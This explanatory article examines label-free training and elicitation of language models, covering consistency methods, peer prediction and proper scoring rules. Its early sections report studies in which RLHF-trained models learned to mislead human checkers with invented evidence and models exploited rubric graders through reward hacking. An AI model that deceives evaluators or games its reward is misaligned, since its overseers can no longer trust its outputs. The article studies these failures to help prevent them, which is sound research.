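# Can training on consistency, without ground truth, stay anchored to truth?

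## Training on agreement when there is no answer key

Some methods train language models, or read answers out of them, without being given the correct ones. They favour answers that fit together, meaning that the answers do not contradict each other, that a model can predict them from one another, or that several models give them separately. These methods are based on the idea that true answers fit together because they all describe the same world, but false answers can fit together too.

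*Ground truth* means correct answers, known independently of the model, that someone can use to check its outputs. A *label-free signal* is a training or scoring signal that needs no ground truth.

### Why anyone would do this

A language model begins as a *pretrained model*, which has learned only to predict how a text continues, by assigning probabilities to what might come next. Developers have two main ways to train it to answer questions well. In *fine-tuning*, they continue the training on a smaller set of examples that show the wanted answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods require some way to identify good answers.

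A program can often check answers in mathematics and code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the recent progress of reasoning models to rewards based on such checks, and describes the reward nearly everywhere else as a proxy, such as a written rubric or another model's judgement. Proxies contain errors, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the ones that increase the reward.

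In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human checkers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed correctness. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one of two reward designs. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false answer. Checkers would presumably have done better with more time, but harder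 questions take longer to check.

Replacing the people with a grading model does not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader marks as met or unmet. At intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise, which is much better but still leaves plenty of grading errors to exploit.

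Experts miss many errors even when no model is being trained against them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI safety research includes many such tasks, and that human approval of the work on them does not show that it is correct. One remedy they discuss is to train on easier tasks that people can check and rely on the training to carry over to harder ones. Another is to strengthen the checking, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that a person can judge.

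A more radical option is to drop outside labels altogether. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call this unsupervised elicitation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early case for it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They pointed out that imitating human text can teach a model human misconceptions, and that rewarding what raters like can teach it to satisfy raters. But a pretrained model may well represent internally whether a sentence is true, since truth is useful for many tasks. If so, the developer only has to find that representation, and can search for it using the *consistency conditions* that truth obeys. These are rules that a set of answers must respect, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues supposed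 that few other things inside a model would obey them.

### Three places to look for a signal

Label-free methods read a feature from inside the model, let the model label its own data, or reward agreement among samples or models.

While a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that is trained on these numbers without changing the model. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes or no depending on the total. The weights define one direction in the space of activations. Researchers normally set them using labelled examples, but a label-free probe gets them from a consistency condition. For example, contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, looks for weights that give a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores.

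Self-labelling methods use a model's predictions rather than its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that follow simple logical rules and each of which the pretrained model can predict from the others. Developers can then fine-tune the model on those labels as if a person had written them.

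Agreement can also serve directly as a reward. A developer can sample many answers to one question from a single model and reward the most common one, or ask several models the same question and reward each according to how its answer relates to the others'. The second method is a form of *peer prediction*, which game theorists developed for reports that nobody can check.

### What the labels might be tracking

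The labels that one of these methods produces might match what is true, what the model represents as true, what most people or models say, or what some character in the text believes. These four mostly coincide on easy questions, so good results there do little to show which one the labels match.

A method that reads a single model can at best recover what that model represents as true, and the model may be wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it assigned to the candidate solutions, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got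 44% to 49% at every model size tried in this comparison, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models did prefer the correct solution when a different false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. These are toy models, but the result casts some doubt on the expectation that pretraining weeds out coherent falsehoods.

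Learning to say what people would say is also different from learning to say what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train it to answer questions about what is happening in the room. It might learn to translate its own picture of the situation into human terms (the "direct translator"), or it might learn to work out what a person would conclude from watching the video (the "human simulator"). The two give identical answers wherever people can judge correctly, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them, but their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera.

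Agreement among models has the same weakness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the point that two language models can agree that a response is balanced when a specialist would not. In its tests a frontier model without calibration to expert judgement matched the experts' consensus poorly, and rewriting the prompt did not close the gap. (Expert consensus is a consensus too, of course, only a better informed one.)

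A model may also represent the beliefs of characters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe are useful for predicting internet text. Such beliefs are about as logically consistent as the truth. For example, someone who thinks a film is good does not also think it is not good. Burns and colleagues relied on there being few such alternatives to truth, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. A good part of the case for label-free methods depends on who is right.

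### Four statements, labelled twice

Suppose we have four political statements, each clearly true or clearly false, and their negations. We give each of these eight statements two labels. The truth label is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The leaning label is 1 if a US Democratic politician would be more likely to say it, and 0 if a Republican would.

| Statement | Truth | Leaning | Negation | Truth | Leaning |
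|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Some people with full-time jobs live in poverty. | 1 | 1 | Nobody with a full-time job lives in poverty. | 0 | 0 |
| B. Income tax reduces workers' take-home pay. | 1 | 0 | Income tax does not reduce workers' take-home pay. | 0 | 1 |
| C. No billionaire has ever paid any tax. | 0 | 1 | At least one billionaire has paid some tax. | 1 | 0 |
| D. The United States has no border guards. | 0 | 0 | The United States has border guards. | 1 | 1 |

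In every row, the statement and its negation get opposite truth labels. They also get opposite leaning labels, because a politician who denies one party's talking point tends to sound like the other party.

Both labellings are also predictable from a simple rule. If the labels in row D are hidden, they can be worked out from the other three rows. When A, B and C are labelled 1, 1 and 0, the rule "1 means true" fits and "1 means Democratic" does not, so D should get 0. When they are labelled 1, 0 and 1, only the leaning rule fits, and it also gives D a 0. The same works whichever row is hidden. The two labellings agree only on A and D, so a method that settled on leaning would satisfy both conditions but score 50% against the truth, which is chance level.

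Eight sentences admit 2⁸ = 256 labellings. The negation rule leaves one free choice per row, so 2⁴ = 16 remain, and logic rules out none of these because the four statements have no logical bearing on each other. Requiring predictability removes some of them. For instance, a labelling that gives 1 to statement A and 0 to B, C and D fails the covering test, because the three zeros suggest that A should also be 0, but Leaning passes.

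The same thing can happen with real data. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a dataset of political claims, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. They applied a range of methods to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The labels these methods produced matched stance better than correctness when the prompt asked for stance. When the prompt asked for correctness, all but one kind of method still produced labels that matched stance better.

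### Three ways to lose the truth

A method can drift into *constant answers*, giving the same response whatever the question. If all eight sentences in the table are labelled 1, the labels are perfectly predictable, and Wen and colleagues added logical checks to ICM partly because a uniform label inflates the predictability score. Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one rules out this labelling. It still allows every sentence to have a probability of one half, which Burns and colleagues blocked by adding a separate reward for confidence. It also allows a method to call every statement in the left half of the table true and every negation false, which amounts to answering "yes" to everything.

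*Relabelling* means swapping true and false in every answer. After the swap, the statements in each pair still disagree, and the rule is as simple as before. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes its method as learning from each pair only that the two statements differ in truth value, not which one is true. One bit of outside information then fixes the direction. Burns and colleagues supplied that bit in their evaluations by scoring both orientations against the correct answers and keeping the better one. They also suggested a way to do without it, using conjunctions. "A and C" is true only if both parts are, and reversed labels break this rule. Even without conjunctions, relabelling is easy to fix with one statement whose truth is beyond doubt, or a handful if the labels are noisy.

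A *salient non-truth feature* is a property of the inputs other than truth, such as party leaning, that the model represents so strongly that a label-free method may find it first. One bit of outside information can't correct this, because flipping the labels only reverses the leaning. Some checked answers would expose the mistake, but people want these methods for questions that have no checked answers, where Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure may go unnoticed.

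Suppose a method gives each set of labels *y* a score *U*(*y*), using only the questions and the models, and let *y*\* be the true labels. A consistency condition can show that *y*\* is among the labellings with a good score. To stay anchored to truth, the method also needs *y*\* to score strictly better than every other labelling, and its search or training has to reach *y*\*. If swapping all the labels leaves *U* unchanged, then *U*(1 − *y*\*) = *U*(*y*\*), and no amount of data or computing power will break the tie. The true labels *y*\* and the leaning labels *l* both satisfy the logical rules, so any gap between *U*(*y*\*) and *U*(*l*) has to come from something else, perhaps how strongly the model represents each or what separate models have in common besides the facts.

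## Why rewarding agreement on one question also rewards empty answers

Peer prediction began as a way to pay people, such as customers who review restaurants or students who grade one another's essays, for their answers. The *designer*, who sets the payments, can only compare these answers with each other.

The theory treats this as a game. Each *agent* privately observes something about the question, called a *signal*, and then makes a *report*, which may differ from the signal. A *strategy* is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing a report after each possible signal, such as "report what you saw" or "always say yes". The designer then makes a *payment* that depends only on the reports, which for a model in training would be the reward. A set of strategies, one per agent, is an *equilibrium* if no agent can expect to earn more by changing strategy alone. It is *strict* if any agent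 who did so would expect to earn less.

Honesty, in this literature, means reporting one's signal, even if the signal happens to be wrong.

### Paying for a match

The simplest scheme is *output agreement*, which gives an agent a reward of 1 if its report matches a peer's and 0 otherwise. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used the idea in a 2004 computer game that got people to label images.

Suppose two agents each read a yes/no fact correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of all facts are "yes". If both report honestly, they match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, an agent who has seen "no" expects 0.68 from reporting "no" and 0.32 from reporting "yes". The reverse is true for an agent who has seen "yes", so honesty is an equilibrium.

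But if both agents always say "yes", they match every time and earn 1. Neither has a reason to stop, since a lone "no" would earn nothing. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports do not depend on what the agents observed. It earns a higher reward than honesty and takes less work, because neither agent has to look at the question.

Now suppose that 90% of facts are "yes". An agent will correctly see "no" for 8% of facts and mistakenly see "no" for another 18%. After seeing "no", the agent should therefore think the fact is "yes" with probability 18/26, or about 69%. The peer will see "yes" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 62%. If the peer reports honestly, reporting "yes" earns 0.62 and reporting "no" earns 0.38, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. When agents are right 80% of the time, honesty is an equilibrium only if the share of "yes" facts is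 between 20% and 80%.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a payment for agreement would encourage the unhappy buyer to keep quiet. Output agreement thus discourages the reports that would be most informative to the designer.

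In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) state that rewarding simple agreement supports honesty when each agent believes a peer is most likely to observe what the agent observed. They think this condition is reasonable when people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but too strong for product reviews. A weaker condition is that observing an answer raises the probability that a peer observed it too by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. The 90% example meets only the weaker condition, because seeing "no" raises the chance of a peer's "no" from 26% to 38%, but "yes" remains more likely.

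### Paying for a forecast

A better scheme would reward the agent for that rise from 26% to 38%. Designers can do this with a *proper scoring rule*, which scores a forecaster on the probability they stated and what then happened. A rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability lowers their expected score.

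Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster who states probability *q* earns *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. Anyone who thinks the event more likely than not should then say 100%. The Brier rule, in one common form, pays 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − 2*q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* can expect

1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*q* − *p*)².

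Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise.

Scoring rules normally need an event everyone can eventually see, such as tomorrow's weather. Miller and colleagues use a peer's report instead. The agent reports a signal, and the designer works out what someone with that signal ought to believe about the peer's report. The designer then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report. If the peer is honest, an honest report produces the forecast the agent believes, and any other report produces a worse one. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything but does have to trust the designer's calculation.

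Miller and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on how common each type of product is and how often each type produces each signal, and that the designer knows these frequencies too. Different signals must also lead to different beliefs about the peer, which they show fails only by coincidence. A review site could estimate the frequencies from past ratings, but it is hard to see where they would come from for new kinds of questions.

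In the 90% example, a report of "yes" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 78%, and a report of "no" becomes a forecast of 62%. Under the Brier rule, an agent who has seen "no" expects a score of 0.53 for reporting "no" and 0.47 for reporting "yes". An agent who has seen "yes" expects 0.66 for reporting "yes" and 0.60 for reporting "no". The repair therefore works in the sense that it makes honesty an equilibrium again.

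However, it does not get rid of the empty answers. If both agents always say "yes", each report still becomes a 78% forecast that the peer will say "yes". The peer always does, so each agent scores 0.91, compared with an average of 0.63 for honest agents.

### Seven ways to play the same game

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found every equilibrium of this game with two possible signals. They assumed that the agents are interchangeable and that seeing a signal makes an agent think others are more likely to have seen it too. There are always seven to nine equilibria, and in each one all agents use the same strategy. Which strategies appear depends on the break-even point, the probability of a peer's "yes" at which an agent earns the same from either report.

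In the 90% example with the Brier rule, the break-even point is about 70%. The theorem then gives seven equilibria, shown here with the average payment in each.

| Says "yes" after seeing "yes" | Says "yes" after seeing "no" | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 22% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0% (honesty) | 0.63 |
| 62% | 100% | 0.58 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.57 |
| 89% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.24 |

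Honesty ranks third by reward. The agents in the second row use their signals but change about a fifth of their "no"s to "yes", which gets them a higher reward than honesty would. Punishing constant answers would not be enough to make honesty the highest-reward strategy.

Kong and colleagues solve this in two steps. First, they choose a different scoring rule, under which honesty scores higher than every other equilibrium except the constant answers. For the 90% example, one of their formulas gives 1 when both agents say "no", about 0.42 when both say "yes", and 0 when they differ. Honesty then averages 0.341, slightly more than the 0.333 for the next best strategies that use the signal, but "always no" now earns the maximum of 1.

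The second step penalizes an agent whenever all the *other* agents give the same report. Agents cannot affect their own penalties, so the penalty doesn't change any agent's best response, and the equilibria stay the same. But in the two constant equilibria, where all agents always give the same report, every agent is penalized every time. A large enough penalty therefore makes honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward.

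The scheme needs enough agents that honest ones rarely agree unanimously by chance. In one unfavourable case that Kong and colleagues calculated, at most 30 agents were needed, but they found the task impossible with two. The designer must still know the agents' shared beliefs, and "yes" and "no" signals must not be equally common. If the signals are equally common, the relabelling problem returns, and agents who swap every answer earn exactly what honest agents earn under any scoring rule. In the even-odds example, two agents who both report the opposite of what they saw still match 68% of the time.

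Kong and colleagues describe an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Participants reported their signals truthfully more often when paid a flat fee than when paid by peer prediction. The experimenters had told them the payments but not that honesty was an equilibrium, and the task took little effort, so the conditions favored the flat fee. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents will settle on honesty just because it is one of the equilibria.

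### Other repairs for a single question

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings had earlier tried to remove the bad equilibria rather than make them pay less. They had a computer search for payments that meet stated conditions. In most situations, they found payments that make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy and nobody randomises. They left open what happens when agents randomise. They also found that several equilibria always remain if agents can coordinate after seeing their signals.

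The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues reduces what the designer must know. Agents must still share a belief before they observe anything, and the designer must know that belief approximately, but each agent can update it in their own way. The designer publishes a running tally of reports, which gradually becomes a good estimate of the shared belief.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) does not require the designer to know the shared belief. It asks each agent for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the agents collectively predicted.

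In the 90% example with a large honest crowd, people who saw "no" predict that 38% of the crowd will say "no", and people who saw "yes" predict 22%. If the fact is "no", 80% of the crowd says "no" but the average prediction is about 35%, so "no" is surprisingly common. If the fact is "yes", 80% says "yes" and the average prediction is about 75%, so "yes" is surprisingly common. An agent who has seen "no" still thinks the fact is probably "yes", but would gain so much more from answering "no" if the fact were "no" that honesty has the higher expected reward.

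If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, "yes" is exactly as common as predicted and earns no bonus. No equilibrium gives a higher expected bonus than honesty, but some can equal it, such as one in which everybody swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions. Kong and colleagues also point out that Prelec's guarantee holds only with infinitely many agents. A later version, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, works with three.

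*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) makes empty reports earn zero in a different way. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state a probability that the answer is "yes". After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The designer treats the final forecast as a stand-in for the truth, because the last agent has seen the most information, and pays earlier agents for how far they moved the forecast towards it.

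Specifically, if the final forecast is *r*, an agent who changes the market's forecast from *q* to *q*′ earns

*r* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*)).

If the final forecast is 90%, a forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% scores about 0.25. A forecaster who repeats 50% scores zero, and if everyone repeats the same number, everyone scores zero.

An agent might cheat by misleading the final forecaster, who sees its report. If the final forecaster couldn't see the report, the agent might instead shift it towards what people believed at the outset. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent both by having many other agents, each with new information, report between an agent and the one who settles its payment. The last few agents don't have enough others after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

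The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes rational agents who share a starting belief, a large pool of informed participants, and signals that are independent once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption is strong. If many agents share a source of error, the final forecast will contain that error, and the market will pay agents for moving towards it.

### When the empty equilibrium attracts

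Most of these repairs change the rewards in the empty equilibria but don't eliminate those equilibria. Once agents are in one, no agent has a reason to leave it unless others do too. So it matters where agents end up if they start out roughly honest and adjust as they go.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this under the more realistic assumption that agents' signals are more detailed than their reports. Someone who grades an essay, for example, has more in mind than "good" or "bad". In the paper's model, each signal is a number and each report is "high" or "low". The designer announces a threshold, and agents are supposed to report "high" when their signal is above it.

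In the main example, an agent's signal is the sum of two random numbers, one shared by all the agents and one that is private noise. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the designer pays for output agreement and announces a threshold of 0.1. For an agent with a signal of 0.11, the truthful report is "high". But part of that signal is probably noise, so the agent should expect a peer's signal to be closer to zero. The chance that the peer's signal exceeds 0.1 is only about 48%, so the agent does better by reporting "low".

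Other agents just above the threshold reason the same way and also report "low", which raises the effective threshold. The agents just above the new threshold then have a reason to switch too. If everyone else uses a threshold *τ*, the best reply is a threshold of *τ*/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' signals. Here *ρ* is one half, so the best reply is twice the current threshold.

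Frongillo and colleagues assume that a small fraction of agents switch to their best reply in each round, and simplify by treating all agents as if they used the average threshold. If a tenth of the agents switch each round, the threshold grows by 10% a round. Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 0.1. At first, 47% of reports are "high". After 30 rounds the threshold is about 1.7 and 11% of reports are "high", and after 40 rounds fewer than one in a thousand are. If the designer had announced −0.1, the reports would have drifted towards "always high" instead.

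A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but it is *unstable*, meaning that a small disturbance grows. The two constant answers are *stable*, since agents who start near one move back to it. The designer rarely knows the distribution of signals exactly and so cannot expect to hit the unstable point. Stability also matters for the training runs discussed later, because reinforcement learning changes a model's strategy in small steps.

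How far this result generalises depends on *G*(*x*), the probability that a peer's signal is at or below *x* when one's own signal is exactly *x*. An agent whose signal is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two reports, so a finite threshold can be an equilibrium only where *G* equals one half. Frongillo and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium is unstable if *G* is rising there and stable if *G* is falling, provided that a higher signal always makes a high peer signal more likely. When signals cluster around a single peak, *G* normally rises throughout, because agents with extreme signals expect others to be less extreme. In numerical tests with lopsided distributions, the informative threshold moved towards the longer tail but stayed unstable.

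They found an exception. If signals cluster around two well-separated peaks, and all the agents draw from the same peak on any given question, a threshold between the peaks can be stable because few signals fall near it and so few agents have reason to switch answers. The signals are then effectively yes/no, which suggests that output agreement is safest on clear-cut questions, where people need it least. Even then, the constant answers usually remain stable too, and a group that starts too far to one side will end up giving that side's answer to every question.

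Other payment schemes do better. Frongillo and colleagues examined one by Dasgupta and Ghosh that compares reports across several questions and subtracts the rate at which agents would match by chance. Under this scheme, the constant answers in the bell-curve example are instead unstable, and every finite threshold moves to zero. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which uses a single question, has the same equilibria with the same stability.

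The agents then use their signals, but the designer cannot choose the threshold. If a teacher announced a strict pass mark, the graders would drift away from it until they passed half the essays. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer reports than the designer needs. With four grades and a multi-question payment that counts neighbouring grades as a match, the thresholds in the bell-curve example settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can use any of the three as the pass mark, which would pass roughly 70%, 50% or 30% of the essays.

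## Scoring rules under which truthful reports are strictly best

When two agents give the same answer to a single question, a designer cannot tell whether both examined the question or both always say "yes". With several similar questions, the designer can tell by comparing one agent's answer to the first question with the other's answer to the second. Agents who always say "yes" still match in this comparison, while honest agents match less often because the facts differ between the two questions.

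### Subtracting the matches that need no looking

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule for yes/no questions. In its simplest form, an agent gains 1 if its report matches a peer's report on the same question, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different question.

If the agents are each right 80% of the time and half the facts are "yes", their honest answers match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones, so each agent earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always say "yes", their answers always match in both comparisons, and each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

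The rule also fixes the case where 90% of facts are "yes", in which output agreement gave an agent who had seen "no" a reason to say "yes". The peer says "no" to 38% of the questions on which the agent has seen "no", but to only 26% of questions in general. Reporting "no" therefore earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12, and reporting "yes" earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. The designer does not need to know these frequencies, because the peer's answer to the other question is a sample of how often the peer says "no".

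Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their scoring rule for paid online workers, who can save effort by guessing. They proved that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more. This holds even if the workers differ in ability, randomise, or change strategy from question to question.

Constant answers are still an equilibrium, but a weak one. Against a peer who always says "yes", every strategy earns zero on average, so an agent loses nothing by becoming honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to get a stronger result. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that each question has a trusted agent who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. Then effort and honesty are essentially the only equilibrium, even if the designer does not know who the trusted agents are. ("Essentially" matters here. If nearly all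 peers reverse their answers, an agent still does best by reversing too.)

### More than two answers

The same rule can reward agents for discarding information when some answers resemble each other. Suppose half the pictures in a batch show dogs, a quarter show apes and a quarter show monkeys. The agents always recognise a dog, but a quarter of the time they mistake an ape for a monkey or a monkey for an ape. Honest agents match on 81% of pictures and would match on 37.5% of unrelated ones, so they score the difference, 0.44. If they both say "ape" for apes and monkeys alike, they always match on the same picture and match half the time on different ones, which raises their score to 0.50.

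Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, showed that the rule is safe if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer, and generally unsafe otherwise. The example breaks this condition because seeing an ape makes it more likely that the peer saw a monkey. The researchers checked the condition on 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other. Most of the grading questions with three or more possible grades failed it, because when one student gives an essay two points out of five, another is more likely to give it three.

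Their *correlated agreement* mechanism instead counts two reports as a match if the corresponding signals occur together more often than they would by chance. In the example, "ape" and "monkey" now match. Honest agents always match on the same picture and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50, and no other pair of strategies earns more.

However, agents who say "ape" for both animals also score 0.50. Shnayder and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. A mechanism is *strongly truthful* if no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty and the only ones that tie with it are those in which both agents relabel their answers in the same way. It is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty and every pair in which at least one agent ignores its signal scores strictly lower. Correlated agreement is always informed truthful, which is enough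 to make looking worthwhile, but it isn't always strongly truthful.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, restate that honesty is a strict equilibrium under this mechanism if no two answers have the same list of matches. "Ape" and "monkey" fail this test because each matches itself and the other, and neither matches "dog". A five-point scale passes if each grade matches only itself and its neighbours.

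The designer has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, though not how strongly. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates these pairs from the reports, but its guarantee is only approximate when the number of questions is finite.

### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a general principle behind such rules, which is to score each agent by the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's. Standard mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the 80% agents on even-odds questions, it is about 0.096 bits per question, and it falls to about 0.034 bits if one agent flips a random 20% of its reports.

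Changing or scrambling one's signal before reporting it is called *garbling*, and an agent rewarded with the mutual information between its report and its peer's can never gain by it. The agent produces its report from its signal, perhaps with some added randomness of its own, so the report cannot carry more information about the peer than the signal did. This is the *data processing inequality*. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, count any measure as a mutual information if it has this property and is zero when the two agents' reports are unrelated.

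The designer sees only a limited number of reports, not the probabilities behind them, but the payment must equal the measure on average whatever those probabilities are. With *k* questions, the probability of any particular batch of reports is a product of *k* probabilities, one for each question. The average payment is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial in the probabilities. Standard mutual information contains logarithms of the probabilities and is not a polynomial, so no payment based on a fixed number of questions can equal it exactly on average.

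### The determinant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a polynomial measure computed from a table of how often each pair of reports occurs. For honest agents who are right 80% of the time, and even odds, the table is as follows.

| | Peer says "yes" | Peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "yes" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Agent says "no" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

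The *determinant* of a two-by-two table is the product of the two entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. Here it is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If the reports are unrelated, the rows are proportional to each other and the determinant is zero.

A strategy can also be written as a table, which gives the probability of each report after each signal. An agent who flips 20% of its reports has the rows 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.8, with determinant 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6. The table of reports is the matrix product of this table and the table of signals, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. The flips therefore reduce the determinant from 0.09 to 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. A strategy's determinant lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only if the strategy relabels the answers one for one. Any other strategy moves the determinant for the reports closer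 to zero, unless it was zero already. This is true for any number of answers.

| What the agents do | Same-question minus different-question matches | Determinant | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| One flips 20% of its reports | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.0029 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reverses every report | −0.18 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |
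| Both reverse every report | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

For yes/no questions, the Dasgupta and Ghosh score is twice the determinant. Kong's mechanism pays in proportion to the determinant's square. Squaring means the payment cannot detect when one agent reverses its answers, but it makes honesty a best reply to anything the peer does, including reversal. The designer also does not need to know whether the agents tend to agree or disagree, or which answers go together.

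To compute the payment, the designer splits the questions into two sets, tabulates how often each pair of reports occurs in each set, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. In Kong's example, two agents tend to give opposite answers to 11 questions. The determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24.

The smallest version for yes/no questions has two questions in each set. A set's determinant is 1 if both agents gave one "yes" and one "no" and their answers matched, −1 if both gave one of each but their answers were opposite, and 0 otherwise. For the honest 80% agents, the average is 0.18 for each set and 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324 for the payment. Individual payments are very noisy, coming to 1 in about 5.6% of batches, −1 in about 2.4%, and 0 in the other 92%. More questions help, and Aznag and colleagues give the formula whose payments vary least around their average for any fixed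 number of yes/no questions.

Kong's mechanism needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so four for yes/no questions and ten for a five-point scale. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that no mechanism of this kind works with fewer. Aznag and colleagues had already settled the yes/no case. With three questions or fewer, the only measure that works gives everyone zero. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only one, apart from rescaling, and with six there are others. Dasgupta and Ghosh need fewer questions because they assume that agents agree more often than chance.

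The limit applies to a fixed number of questions. Aznag and colleagues also constructed a payment that uses a random number of questions. It works for any number of answers and needs fewer than three questions on average, though a particular batch may need many more.

### What "strictly best" means

Under Kong's mechanism, no strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty, whatever the other agents do. Every other strategy except relabelling has a strictly lower expected payment if the agent believes that, for at least one honest peer, the joint probability table of the agent's signals and the peer's has a non-zero determinant. A relabelling strategy permutes the possible answers in the same way on every question. Besides honesty, there is one such strategy with two possible answers and 119 with five.

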